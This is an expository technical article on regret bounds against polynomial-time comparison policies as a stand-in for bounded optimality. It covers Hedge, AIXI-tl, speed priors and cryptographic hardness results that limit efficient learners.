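# Regret bounds against polynomial-time comparison policies as surrogates for bounded optimality

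## Bounded optimality, regret and polynomial time

Bounded optimality is a standard of rational behaviour for agents with limited computing time and memory. An agent program meets the standard when no other program that could run on the same machine would do better, on average, in the environments its designer has in mind. The idea became common in artificial intelligence research in the mid-1980s as an alternative to the ideal agent of economics and philosophy, which always takes the best action, however much computation it takes to find it.

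Bounded-optimal programs are very hard to find outside small, well-understood cases. As a substitute, learning theorists can sometimes prove that, over a long run, a learning algorithm's total reward falls only slightly short of what the best rule in some large but computationally limited collection would have received. The shortfall is the algorithm's *regret*, and a theorem that limits it is a *regret bound*.

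### Policies, programs and machines

The standard definitions come from *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995). At each step, an agent receives an observation and takes an action. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or a probability distribution over actions, for each history of observations and actions. An *environment* consists of a set of states, a starting state, a rule for how each action changes the state, and a rule for what the agent observes in each state. These definitions don't involve computation. A policy is a mathematical function, so a perfect policy for chess exists whether or not anyone could ever compute its moves.

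Computation is modelled by a *machine*, which at each time step takes an agent program, the program's internal state and the latest observation, executes a finite number of instructions, and outputs a new internal state and an action. If the program has not decided by the end of the step, the action may be null, and the environment continues without waiting. An *agent program* on a given machine therefore implements a policy that includes any delays. Russell and Subramanian call a policy feasible on a machine *M* if some program can implement it there. Far fewer policies are feasible on *M* than are computable, because the program must return the right action on time rather than just eventually.

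### The best program for a machine

Suppose the designer has a utility function that scores whole histories of the environment, and a probability distribution over a set **E** of environments. Write $V(l, M, \mathbf{E})$ for the expected score of program $l$ on machine $M$, and $\mathcal{L}_M$ for the set of programs that $M$ can run. A program $p$ in that set is bounded-optimal if no other scores higher:

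$$V(p, M, \mathbf{E}) \geq V(l, M, \mathbf{E}) \quad \text{for every } l \in \mathcal{L}_M.$$

Perfect rationality asks the same of a policy, with all other policies as its rivals, feasible or not.

Russell and Subramanian use tournament chess on a personal computer to explain why we should rank programs, even though the agent's actions are what matter in the end. One can write a program that finds the best move in every position by searching the game tree to the end. That program does not implement the policy of always playing the best move, because it loses on time while still searching. A standard that ranks actions can therefore rank highest an action that no program produces in time.

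An intermediate proposal, which Russell and Subramanian trace to the statistician I. J. Good, is that the agent should carry out the best combination of computation and action for each decision. But finding that combination is itself a computation, and often a harder one than the original problem. Ranking whole programs instead avoids this regress, because a program's score already includes the effect of any time it spends choosing which computations to run. It also guarantees that the standard can be met. A computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold at most $2^{2^{26}}$ different programs, and since this number is finite, at least one of them has the highest expected score.

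An example from the same paper shows how the best program depends on the machine. An agent has three decision procedures, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and give answers worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. A deadline falls at random in the next ten seconds, and an agent with no answer by then gets nothing. The slowest procedure gives the best answers but finishes in time with probability only 0.3, so running it alone has an expected value of 0.21. The five-second procedure finishes in time with probability 0.5, for an expected value of 0.25, and no sequence of the three does better. On a machine twice as fast, the slowest procedure is better than the middle one, with an expected value of 0.455 against 0.375.

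Russell and Subramanian give algorithms that construct a bounded-optimal program for agents built from a fixed stock of procedures like these. In their simulation of a mail-sorting machine, the optimal sequence of neural networks beat the best single network by about 7% at the best arrival rate, with no extra hardware. They thought strict bounded optimality would probably be difficult to achieve in larger spaces of programs.

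Their remedy was to borrow the slack that complexity theory allows itself when it ignores constant factors in running time. Let $W_n(l, M)$ be the lowest score of program $l$ on machine $M$ over the environments in **E** of complexity $n$, and let $kM$ be the machine $M$ made $k$ times faster. (A parallel definition gives it $k$ times the memory.) The program $l$ is *asymptotically bounded-optimal* if there are constants $k$ and $n_0$ such that

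$$W_n(l, kM) \geq W_n(l', M) \quad \text{for every program } l' \text{ and every } n > n_0.$$

The speed-up $k$ and cut-off $n_0$ are fixed before the rival program $l'$ and the problem size, so the same pair must work against every rival at every size above $n_0$. Below $n_0$, the program's performance is unconstrained. An average-case version compares expected scores over the whole of **E** and needs only the constant $k$. In both versions, the program runs on a machine $k$ times faster. Letting it run $k$ times longer on the original machine would not work, because these programs control their own computation time and the environment's deadlines stay fixed.

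The definition does not limit the size of $k$. A program that needed a machine a billion times faster would qualify, and Russell and Subramanian concede that they would not be satisfied with the result if the constant were enormous.

### Regret

Bounded optimality compares a program with every rival on its machine. Regret compares a learner with a chosen set of policies, the *comparison class* $\Pi$. If $r_t(\pi)$ is the reward that policy $\pi$ earns in round $t$, the regret after $T$ rounds is

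$$\text{Reg}_T(\Pi) = \max_{\pi \in \Pi} \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(\pi) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(\text{learner}).$$

The maximum is taken after the fact, so the benchmark is the member of the class that did best in hindsight. Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, write the same quantity for prediction, with losses in place of rewards. Prediction is the simplest case because the learner's guesses do not affect the data, so one can score every member of the class on the same sequence. When actions change what happens later, $r_t(\pi)$ needs a more careful definition.

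Regret is *sublinear* when it grows more slowly than $T$, so that the average shortfall per round goes to zero. For example, the exponential weights algorithm picks one of $N$ predictors at random each round, and a predictor's probability of being picked shrinks exponentially with its past losses. Foster and Rakhlin prove that if each loss is between 0 and 1, the algorithm's expected regret is at most $\sqrt{T \ln N / 2}$, whatever the data. With a thousand predictors and 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 186, or 0.019 per round. With a million rounds, it is about 1,860, or 0.0019 per round.

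The bound depends on the size of the class only through its logarithm. Going from a thousand predictors to a million multiplies the bound by about 1.4, which is why theorists can use very large comparison classes as far as data are concerned, though computing time may still limit them.

### Polynomial time

An algorithm runs in *polynomial time* if, on an input of length $n$, its number of steps is at most a constant times a fixed power of $n$. When $n = 100$, an algorithm that takes $n^3$ steps needs a million, and one that takes $2^n$ steps needs about $10^{30}$. Theorists use polynomial time as a rough stand-in for "feasible in practice". Ordinary computers can simulate one another with at most a polynomial slowdown, so the notion does not depend on the choice of machine.

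Ghugare, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Computation in Reinforcement Learning*, use this kind of limit to define a class of policies. Their class $\Pi_t$ contains every deterministic policy that a Turing machine with a program of capped length can compute in at most $t(n)$ steps, where $n$ is the number of bits in the description of the current state. They prove that if a time budget $g$ is smaller than $t$ by somewhat more than a logarithmic factor, there is a decision problem whose optimal policy runs within a constant multiple of $t$, while every policy in $\Pi_g$ scores arbitrarily lower. So a policy guaranteed to do nearly as well as every quadratic-time policy may still score far below a cubic-time one.

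The learner must also be fast, and requiring it to run in polynomial time with sublinear regret does not ensure this. Kosoy and Pathak (2026) explain why in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, using Pitt's delaying trick. Suppose a learner needs $2^n$ steps of computation on a problem of size $n$. It can act arbitrarily for the first $2^n$ rounds and only then start the computation. By then its history is about $2^n$ long, so the computation is polynomial in the length of the input. The regret is still sublinear, because the number of wasted rounds is fixed for any given $n$ while $T$ goes to infinity. With $n = 100$, though, the learner does nothing useful for about $10^{30}$ rounds.

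Kosoy and Pathak therefore call a learner computationally efficient only if it runs in time polynomial in $T$ and in the length $|\phi|$ of the problem's description, and if for some constant $\alpha > 0$

$$\text{Reg}_T \leq \text{poly}(|\phi|) \cdot T^{1-\alpha}.$$

The delaying learner fails this test because its regret can grow linearly in $T$ for exponentially many rounds. Kosoy and Pathak measure regret against the best reward that a player who knew the true hypothesis could guarantee, rather than against the best policy in a class, but the same form of requirement works for both benchmarks.

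### Realizable and agnostic learning

Learning is *realizable* when some member of the class is exactly right, for instance when one of the predictors generates the labels. It is *agnostic* when no member has to be exactly right and the learner only has to do about as well as the best one. Realizability is convenient to assume but often implausible. As Kosoy and Pathak point out, it requires the agent to be more expressive than its environment, and it fails once the environment contains other agents as powerful as the learner. A bounded agent in a large world is mostly in the agnostic situation. In supervised learning, where the learner trains on labelled examples, some natural problems are easy in the realizable case but computationally intractable in the agnostic one.

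The amount of data needed to learn a class depends on the class's richness, which has two standard measures for yes-or-no predictions. The *VC dimension* (after Vapnik and Chervonenkis) is the size of the largest set of points that members of the class can label in every possible way, and it governs learning from independent examples. The *Littlestone dimension* is the greatest depth of a tree of questions, each depending on the answers so far, such that every possible sequence of answers matches some member of the class. It governs learning when an adversary chooses the examples one by one. *Multiclass Online Learning and Uniform Convergence* (2023) gives the best achievable regret in the adversarial case as roughly the square root of the product of the Littlestone dimension and $T$.

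A class's VC dimension and Littlestone dimension can be far apart. Threshold rules label a number 1 if it lies above some cut-off and 0 otherwise. Their VC dimension is 1, since no threshold labels the smaller of two numbers 1 and the larger 0. Their Littlestone dimension is infinite because an adversary can keep presenting a number from the middle of the range where the cut-off might still lie, and whichever label it then announces, some cut-off fits everything so far. *Learning with Simulators* (Voitovych, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) cites thresholds as a class that is easy to learn from independent data and impossible to learn against a full adversary. Both dimensions count only examples, not computation time, so a class can have a small dimension and still be impossible for any fast algorithm to learn.

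### The substitution

Bounded optimality requires an agent to run the best program for its machine. The surrogate instead requires it to do nearly as well as every policy in a computationally limited class. For example, the class might be all policies that run in time $n^2$ and have short programs, and the theorem to prove would be that some polynomial-time learner has regret of at most $\text{poly}(n) \cdot T^{1-\alpha}$ against it. This requirement doesn't depend on a particular machine's speed and memory, and it allows an average shortfall that shrinks over time instead of demanding exact optimality. It is not obvious that it is an adequate substitute for bounded optimality.

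Russell and Subramanian had already proved a partial result. In one of their theorems, an agnostic learning algorithm produces a decision procedure for each possible running time and estimates how good each one is. Each procedure is within $\epsilon$ of the best of its complexity, and the estimates are accurate to within $\epsilon_q$. With high probability, a program assembled from these procedures scores within $\epsilon + 2\epsilon_q$ of the bounded-optimal program. But the learning takes place outside the agent, so neither its computing time nor its mistakes count against the score, and the environment resets after every episode. A regret bound applies to an agent that learns while it acts, so its mistakes while learning reduce its reward.

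Vanessa Kosoy leads the learning-theoretic agenda, an AI alignment research programme that seeks guarantees of this kind as part of a mathematical theory of intelligent agents. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy (2023) lists as an open problem to find a family of hypotheses that is rich enough to model the real world and for which a polynomial-time learner has a good regret bound, assuming no mistake is irreversible.

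## Choosing the comparison policies and counting the cost of testing them all

A regret bound against "every efficient policy" has no definite meaning until we define "efficient", which takes several separate choices. A larger class of policies makes the bound more useful, but the learner then needs more computing time to test them all.

### Specifying the class

The simplest limit caps the number of steps a policy may take in each round. This suits the machine model of bounded optimality, in which a late action is worth nothing. It also lets a learner that simulates the policy know in advance how much computation each round will take. A limit on total time admits more policies. For example, if the limit is an average of 1,000 steps per round over a million rounds, a policy could spend 900 million steps building a table in the first round and then answer from the table in every later round.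 This policy may be excellent, but on a machine with deadlines it would miss the first one and probably many more, so no agent program on that machine implements it.

It also matters whether a policy may keep its working memory from one round to the next. Marcus Hutter (2007), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, allows this and doubts that any practically interesting AI system does without it. A policy that starts afresh each round needs at least $t$ steps to read a history of $t$ rounds, so under a constant limit on steps per round it eventually has to ignore most of its past.

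Another choice is whether to fix the exponent of the time limit. If the limit is a fixed polynomial such as $n^2$, a learner can run every member of the class under that limit, and its own running time can be a polynomial with a larger exponent. But the choice of 2 is arbitrary, and Ghugare and colleagues' result means that policies just beyond the limit can be far better. Admitting all polynomials avoids the arbitrary choice, but then no single time limit fits the class. Any one polynomial limit cuts off some members, and a limit that grows faster than every polynomial lets in policies that don't belong. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, use a single limit. They count a hypothesis about how to act as efficient if it runs in $O(g(t))$ time in round $t$, for some chosen function $g$, and they point out that polynomial time is not a class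 of this form.

Limiting only the running time of the comparison policies leaves the class too large to learn. Suppose that in each round a coin toss decides which of two actions is worth 1, and the other is worth 0. Some program little more than $T$ bits long stores the right action for each of the $T$ rounds and earns $T$. Any learner earns $T/2$ on average, so its regret against that program grows linearly in $T$. Program length must therefore be limited too, and one class Oesterheld and colleagues suggest is "all 8MB computer programs".

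The limits on time and length interact. Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, notes that producing the same output with less work can require a much longer program. For example, a short program can solve a chess endgame by slow search, but a fast program needs the results stored in it. Tightening the time limit without raising the length limit may therefore exclude good policies from the class, because their fast versions are too long.

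The comparison class can also consist of circuits instead of programs. A program is *uniform*, meaning that the same code handles inputs of every size. A circuit is a fixed network of logic gates for one input size, so the circuit for each size can have different information built in, which complexity theorists call *advice*. Circuits arguably fit bounded optimality better, because someone designing a program for one particular machine would build in any useful constant. Testing them all also takes little data, because a circuit of $s$ gates can be described in about $s \log s$ bits. However, the advice may be very hard to find. In Hutter's example, a decryption program is short and fast if it contains the two prime numbers behind the public key, but an algorithm that has only the key must first factor it. Uniform programs avoid this problem only if they are short, since a limit of a few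 thousand bits already leaves room for the secret primes of an ordinary key.

The last choice is which quantity the running time must be polynomial in. A maze with 30 two-way switches has more than a billion configurations, so an algorithm that is polynomial in the number of configurations can be far too slow for a policy that sees only a 30-bit description. If time is polynomial in the length of the description, the limit stays the same however long the agent runs. If it is polynomial in the round number $t$, as with Oesterheld and colleagues, the limit rises over time. A policy allowed quadratic time then has $10^{12}$ steps available in round one million, enough to process its entire history. But a learner whose time limit grows in the same way can also use Pitt's delaying trick, which Kosoy and Pathak's definition of efficiency rules out.

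### Hedge

Once the class is finite, the exponential-weights algorithm, also called *Hedge*, competes with all of it. Let there be $N$ policies, and let $\ell_t^i$ be the loss of policy $i$ in round $t$, a number between 0 and 1. The losses may follow any pattern, provided that the learner's own actions do not change the situations that the policies face. The number of rounds $T$ is known in advance. Hedge works as follows:

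1. Give every policy a weight of 1, and set the learning rate $\eta = \sqrt{8 \ln N / T}$.
2. In each round, run all $N$ policies to see what they would do. Pick one at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and take its action.
3. When the losses are known, multiply the weight of each policy $i$ by $e^{-\eta \ell_t^i}$, and go back to step 2 for the next round.

With $\eta = 0.1$, a policy whose total loss is 50 higher than the leader's has $e^{-5}$, or about 0.7%, of the leader's weight. Hedge still picks it occasionally, and if it starts losing less than the leader, its relative weight recovers.

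The proof follows the total weight $W_t$ of all the policies at the start of round $t$. At the beginning $W_1 = N$. If the best policy has a total loss of $L^*$, its weight at the end is $e^{-\eta L^*}$, and the total weight is at least as large as this one part of it. Hence

$$\ln \frac{W_{T+1}}{W_1} \geq -\eta L^* - \ln N.$$

The total also cannot stay high if the learner does badly. Let $p_t^i$ be the probability with which Hedge picks policy $i$ in round $t$, and let $\bar{\ell}_t = \sum_i p_t^i \ell_t^i$ be its expected loss. By step 3, the total weight shrinks in that round by the factor

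$$\frac{W_{t+1}}{W_t} = \sum_{i=1}^N p_t^i e^{-\eta \ell_t^i}.$$

This is the average of $e^{-\eta \ell}$ over the learner's own random choice. Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality for bounded random quantities, limits the logarithm of such an average to $-\eta \bar{\ell}_t + \eta^2/8$ when the losses lie between 0 and 1. Adding up over all rounds, and writing $\bar{L}$ for the learner's total expected loss, gives

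$$\ln \frac{W_{T+1}}{W_1} \leq -\eta \bar{L} + \frac{\eta^2 T}{8}.$$

The two inequalities together imply

$$\bar{L} - L^* \leq \frac{\ln N}{\eta} + \frac{\eta T}{8}.$$

The first term accounts for the regret from learning slowly, and the second for the regret from reacting too strongly to each round. At $\eta = \sqrt{8 \ln N / T}$ they are equal, and their sum is $\sqrt{T \ln N / 2}$, the bound stated earlier. *Improved learning rates in multi-unit uniform price auctions* (2025) restates the theorem in this form and credits it to Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi's 2006 textbook.

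The regret can hardly be improved. *Optimal Non-Asymptotic Lower Bound on the Minimax Regret* (2015) proves that for every algorithm, however much it computes, some sequence of losses forces a regret whose leading term for large $N$ and $T$ is also $\sqrt{T \ln N / 2}$. When $T$ is not known in advance, *Online mirror descent and dual averaging* (2020) uses a learning rate that falls over time to obtain a bound of $\sqrt{T \ln N}$, which is larger by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$ but holds at every $T$ simultaneously.

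### Testing $2^{100}$ programs

Take as the comparison class all programs of exactly 100 bits, which is less than thirteen characters of ordinary text. There are $2^{100}$ of them, so $\ln N$ is about 69.3. Over $T = 10^6$ rounds, Hedge's regret is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{10^6 \times 69.3}{2}} \approx 5{,}900,$$

or about 0.6% of the largest possible loss per round. As a statement about data this is impressive. A million rounds are enough to do nearly as well as the best of $10^{30}$ programs, whichever one that turns out to be.

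In step 2, Hedge runs every program in every round, which takes about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ runs per round. A computer that performed $10^{18}$ runs a second would need about 40,000 years for one round and 40 billion years for all the rounds. Going from 100-bit to 200-bit programs would raise the regret bound by only 41%, to about 8,300, but it would multiply the computing time by about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$.

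For realistic programs, the gap between the data and the computation required is even larger. An eight-megabyte program has $2^{26}$ bits, about 67 million. To reduce regret to 1% per round against all programs of this size, Hedge needs about 230 billion rounds, a large but not absurd amount of data. But the number of program runs in each round has about 20 million digits.

Hedge can also work without choosing a program length beforehand. Each program of $\ell$ bits starts with weight $2^{-\ell}$ instead of 1, and no program may be the beginning of another, which keeps the total starting weight at or below 1. The same proof, which *Prediction in Online Convex Optimization for Parametrizable Objective Functions* (2019) sets out for general starting weights, then bounds the regret against each program by $\ell \ln 2 / \eta + \eta T / 8$. This guarantee is weaker for longer programs. With $\eta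 = \sqrt{8/T}$ and a million rounds, the bound is about 2,800 for a 10-bit program and 25,000 for a 100-bit one. The learner still has to run all the programs.

All of this assumes that the learner finds out how every policy would have done. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) gives the example of investment, where the next day's prices show how any portfolio would have performed. In medicine, a doctor sees only the outcome of the treatment the patient received. If a learner sees only the loss of the policy it followed, and that loss reveals nothing about the other policies, even the data requirement becomes severe. *Defensive Universal Learning with Experts* (Poland and Hutter, 2005) cites a lower bound for this setting that grows with $\sqrt{N}$ instead of $\sqrt{\ln N}$. For $2^{100}$ programs, $\sqrt{N}$ is about $10^{15}$.

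### The order of limits

There are nevertheless published learners, some of them fast, that compete with every efficient program. Whether this contradicts the arithmetic above depends on the order in which the theorem takes its limits. A *program-by-program* guarantee has the form

$$\text{for every program } p: \quad \limsup_{T \to \infty} \frac{\text{Reg}_T(p)}{T} \leq 0,$$

where $\text{Reg}_T(p)$ is the regret against $p$ alone. Here one fixes the program first and then lets time run on without end. Any quantity that depends only on $p$ counts as a constant, even if it is $2^{100}$. A *class-wide* guarantee instead gives one bound for all programs of length $n$, such as $\text{poly}(n) \cdot T^{1-\alpha}$, and requires the learner's running time to be polynomial in $n$ and $T$.

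The program-by-program guarantee is surprisingly easy to achieve. List all programs in order of length, and stop any program that takes more than $t^2$ steps in round $t$. Divide time into stretches that begin at rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, each twice as long as the one before. At the start of each stretch, restart Hedge with a pool that contains as many programs from the top of the list as there are rounds in the stretch. In round $t$ the pool never has more than $t$ programs, so the learner needs at most about $t^3$ steps, which is polynomial in $t$. Program number $i$ joins before round $2i$, and after that Hedge's bound applies to it in every stretch. The regret against it is therefore at most

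$$2i + c\sqrt{T \ln T}$$

for a constant $c$ that is the same for all programs. As $T$ grows, the average regret per round goes to zero, so this polynomial-time learner eventually matches every program that keeps to the time limit. *Computable universal online learning* (2025) uses a version of the same device, known as the doubling trick, to build a computable learner with sublinear expected regret against an infinite pool of experts.

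However, the term $2i$ grows exponentially with program length. A typical 100-bit program has about $2^{100}$ programs ahead of it on the list, so it joins the pool only after about $10^{30}$ rounds, and until then the learner may do arbitrarily worse than that program. A learner with only polynomial time in the program length $n$ never gets that far. With $n^5$ steps and $n = 100$, for example, it could try at most $10^{10}$ programs even if each ran in a single step, and that is roughly the number of 33-bit programs. Adding programs gradually therefore gives no guarantee for the whole class, and under standard cryptographic assumptions no other efficient method does either.

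Computation explains only part of the gap between the two guarantees. *When Is Inductive Inference Possible?* (2023) gives the example of threshold rules whose cut-off is a rational number, and notes that this class has infinite Littlestone dimension, so no single limit on mistakes holds for all its members. Yet a learner can list the rational numbers and always predict with the first cut-off that fits the data so far. If the $k$th cut-off on the list is the true one, this learner makes at most $k-1$ mistakes.

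Poland and Hutter bound the regret against each program in the harder setting where the learner sees only the losses of the program it followed. Their experts are all the programs of a universal Turing machine, each with prior weight $w = 2^{-\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the program's length. A program joins the pool after about $w^{-16}$ of the learner's decisions, and the learner's regret against it is at most of order $w^{-22} + \ln(1/w) \cdot T^{9/10}$. Capping each program's computation, for instance at $2^t$ steps, makes the learner computable. It then performs asymptotically at least as well as any strategy that respects the cap.

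Poland and Hutter consider a good strategy that takes "mere 500 bits" to write down, and note that its weight of $2^{-500}$ is indistinguishable from zero in any practical situation. With the exponents above, that strategy joins the pool after $2^{8000}$ decisions, and the constant in the regret bound is of the order $2^{11000}$. They conclude that the bounds can matter at most for small classes of experts. They also doubt that the algorithm would learn much faster in practice than the bounds suggest, because it spends so much time exploring bad experts.

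### Time-bounded AIXI

Hutter's AIXI is an ideal agent that considers every computable environment, gives more weight to those with shorter programs, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. Leike's *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) proves that no algorithm can compute AIXI's actions, even if it may revise each answer finitely many times before settling on it. Such algorithms do exist for agents that come arbitrarily close to AIXI in value. Hutter proposed AIXI*tl* as a computable alternative, which is meant to be at least as good as any program of length at most $l$ that uses at most $t$ steps per round.

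AIXI*tl* chooses between programs by their estimates of future reward, whereas Hedge compares their past losses. Each candidate program must output an action and an estimate of the future reward it will obtain. To stop programs from winning with inflated estimates, Hutter admits only those with a proof that they never overestimate their value, where value means expected reward under AIXI's own mixture of environments. The agent first checks which bit strings of length $l_P$ are valid proofs of this kind and keeps the corresponding programs if they are no longer than $l$. Then, in every round, it runs each remaining program for up to $t$ steps, sets the estimate of any program that overruns to zero, and takes the action with the highest estimate.

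Hutter proves that in every situation, this highest estimate is at least as large as that of any program within the limits whose proof fits into $l_P$ bits. The agent takes about $2^l \cdot t$ steps per round, after a set-up phase of about $l_P^2 \cdot 2^{l_P}$ steps. For a fixed $l$, the factor $2^l$ is a constant, so Hutter can say that AIXI*tl* matches the best program in the same time up to a constant factor, though an "unfortunately very large" one. For $l = 100$, the factor is about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$. The set-up phase takes even longer, since a proof about a program is typically much longer than the program. If $l$ is allowed to grow, the running time grows exponentially with it, so the theorem gives no efficient learner for the class as a whole.

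The comparison is also narrower than a regret bound. A program that acts well but cannot justify a high estimate within the time limit loses to one with a worse plan whose estimate is easier to justify, and a program with no short proof is never considered. Hutter thought that removing the factor $2^l$ without giving up universality would "almost certainly be a very difficult task". A related construction of his removes the factor but adds an even larger additive constant, which helps only if time is again allowed to grow without bound.

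### Speed priors

In pure prediction, the closest counterpart is the *speed prior*, a probability distribution over bit strings that favours strings with short, fast programs. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the first one in 2002. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, analyse it alongside a variant of their own:

$$S_{Kt}(x) = \sum_{p \to x} \frac{2^{-|p|}}{t(p, x)}.$$

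The sum runs over all programs $p$ that print the string $x$, where $|p|$ is the program's length and $t(p,x)$ is the time it takes. Adding one bit to a program's length or doubling its running time halves its contribution. One predicts the next bit by comparing the probability of $x$ followed by 0 with that of $x$ followed by 1.

Filan and colleagues prove a loss bound for data from any random source whose probabilities some polynomial-time algorithm can compute up to a constant factor. Over $n$ bits, the predictor's expected loss exceeds that of a predictor that knows the source by at most $O(\sqrt{n \log n})$. Their bound applies to the realizable case, whereas Hedge's needs no assumption about where the data come from. Their bound covers all polynomials at once, but they note that the hidden constants depend on the source. The predictor is also far from efficient, since their method of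 computing $S_{Kt}$ takes doubly exponential time. They show that no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate it well, because such an algorithm could be used to generate a sequence computable in polynomial time that it always mispredicts.

With Schmidhuber's original prior, a predictor needs very little data to find a polynomial-time program that prints the sequence, but the bound on the predictor's computing time is exponential in the program's length. The prior gives a program $p$ a weight of roughly $2^{-2|p|}/t(p,x)$. Filan and colleagues prove that if $p$ prints the whole sequence in polynomial time, the predictor makes only logarithmically many errors on it and takes only polynomial time for each prediction. For a 100-bit program that prints $n$ bits in $n^2$ steps, their argument gives a limit of about 330 errors in the first million bits. The time bound, however, contains a factor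 of $2^{2|p|}$, which the $O$-notation omits because $p$ is fixed. For this program the factor is $2^{200}$, or about $1.6 \times 10^{60}$.

One older result does give a single polynomial-time predictor for a whole class of sources. Filan and colleagues contrast their work with this 1989 theorem of Vovk's, which fixes a polynomial time limit in advance and allows each source to use only logarithmically many bits of its program. There are only polynomially many bit strings of logarithmic length, so the predictor can try them all in polynomial time. But these limits keep the class small. If the allowance at the $n$th bit of data is $\log_2 n$ bits, a source can use only about 20 bits of its program by the millionth bit, and the theorem doesn't cover any source that needs more information than that or more time than the chosen polynomial.

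## Cryptographic limits on matching every efficient predictor

Hedge is slow because it runs every program in every round. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm can find the best program in the whole class of short, fast programs, even when one of them predicts every observation perfectly.

### A predictor with a hidden key

The assumption is that *one-way functions* exist. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to invert. Given its output on a random $n$-bit input, every randomized polynomial-time algorithm has only a negligible probability of finding an input that produces that output. A probability is negligible if, as $n$ grows, it eventually stays below $1/n^c$ for every constant $c$. Multiplying two large primes is a familiar candidate, since nobody has published a fast way for ordinary computers to recover the primes from their product.

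Cryptographers can use any one-way function to build a *pseudorandom function*, a family of functions $F_k$ with one for each $n$-bit key $k$. Anyone with the key can compute the bit $F_k(x)$ for any $n$-bit input $x$ in polynomial time. Without the key, a polynomial-time algorithm that can query $F_k$ at inputs of its choice has only a negligible advantage in distinguishing it from a table of random bits. Liu and Pass (2020), in *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity*, list pseudorandom functions among the cryptographic tools that exist if and only if one-way functions do.

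Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali published the classic construction of a pseudorandom function in 1986. It uses a generator that stretches $n$ random bits into $2n$ bits that no fast algorithm can distinguish from random bits. The function starts with the key as its current string and processes the input bit by bit. At each bit, it applies the generator to the current string and keeps the left half of the result if the bit is 0 and the right half if it is 1. The first bit of the final string is the function's value.

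Consider a prediction problem with $T$ rounds, where $T$ is polynomial in $n$. Someone draws a key $k$ at random and keeps it secret. In round $t$, the learner sees $t$ in binary, predicts a bit, and then sees the correct label $F_k(t)$. The learner earns 1 for each correct prediction and 0 otherwise. The code for $F$ with $k$ written into it is a short, fast program that earns the full $T$.

1. Suppose a polynomial-time learner has an expected reward of at least $(1/2 + \epsilon)T$, where $\epsilon$ is not negligible.
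2. Take a black box that contains either $F_k$ for a random key or a table of coin tosses. Run the learner for $T$ rounds with labels from the box, pick one of the rounds at random, and answer "pseudorandom" if the learner's prediction in that round was correct.
3. If the box contains $F_k$, this test answers "pseudorandom" with probability at least $1/2 + \epsilon$.
4. If the box contains coin tosses, the probability is exactly $1/2$. No input occurs twice, so each label is independent of everything the learner has seen.
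5. The test runs in polynomial time and distinguishes the two cases with advantage $\epsilon$, which contradicts the definition of a pseudorandom function.

Every polynomial-time learner therefore has an expected regret of at least

$$\frac{T}{2} - T \cdot \nu(n)$$

against the program with the key, where $\nu$ is negligible. This contradicts any class-wide bound of the form $n^c \cdot T^{1-\alpha}$. If $T = (4n^c)^{1/\alpha}$, which is still a polynomial in $n$, the bound would limit regret to $T/4$. Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness*, trace the basic observation to Leslie Valiant, who pointed out in 1984 that a pseudorandom function is by definition impossible to learn in polynomial time.

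The learner fails in this problem even though conditions are very favourable. The problem is realizable, the learner's guesses do not affect later inputs, and the labels reveal how every policy in the class would have performed.

For a numerical example, let $n = 128$ and $T = n^3$, or about 2.1 million rounds. The efficient learner's regret is then about 1.05 million, whereas Hedge's bound against the $2^{128}$ programs with different keys is about 9,600. Against all programs of up to 5,000 bits, which should leave room for the code of a compact cipher as well as its key, Hedge's bound is still only about 60,000. (The theorem is about large $n$, so the figure for the efficient learner also assumes that some particular function with 128-bit keys, such as the AES cipher, resists every affordable attack.)

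Since the labels contain no errors, another slow learner does even better than Hedge. It keeps all the keys that fit the labels so far and predicts the label that most of them produce. Each mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining keys, so the learner makes at most 128 mistakes. But like Hedge, it has to go through all $2^{128}$ keys.

### Simpler classes

A similar barrier exists for *parity functions*, which are much simpler than ciphers. A parity function outputs 1 if an odd number of selected bits in its $n$-bit input are 1, and a hidden string $s$ marks which bits are selected. If all labels are correct, each example gives a linear equation for $s$ modulo 2, and a learner can solve the equations by Gaussian elimination after slightly more than $n$ random examples.

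In *learning parity with noise* (LPN), the inputs are random and each label is flipped with some probability $\eta$. Gaussian elimination now fails because it adds equations together and the errors accumulate. *Strongly Refuting Semirandom Linear Systems in Subexponential Time* (2026) gives the correlation between a sum of $m$ equations and the truth as $(1 - 2\eta)^m$. With $\eta = 0.1$ and $n = 128$, elimination typically adds about 64 equations to isolate one bit of $s$, which leaves a correlation of $0.8^{64}$, or about $6 \times 10^{-7}$. An algorithm by Blum, Kalai and Wasserman isolates a bit with far fewer equations, but finding them takes $2^{\Theta(n/\log n)}$ examples and about as much time.

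Yet a few hundred examples contain enough information to determine $s$. Theorists call this a *computational-statistical gap*, because the data are sufficient but, under standard assumptions, no polynomial-time algorithm can solve the problem.

The usual LPN assumption is that no polynomial-time algorithm can tell the noisy labels from coin tosses. If this holds, no efficient learner can predict them noticeably better than chance, by the same argument as for pseudorandom functions. With $\eta = 0.1$, the true parity function errs in a tenth of the rounds and the learner in about half, so the regret is about $0.4T$.

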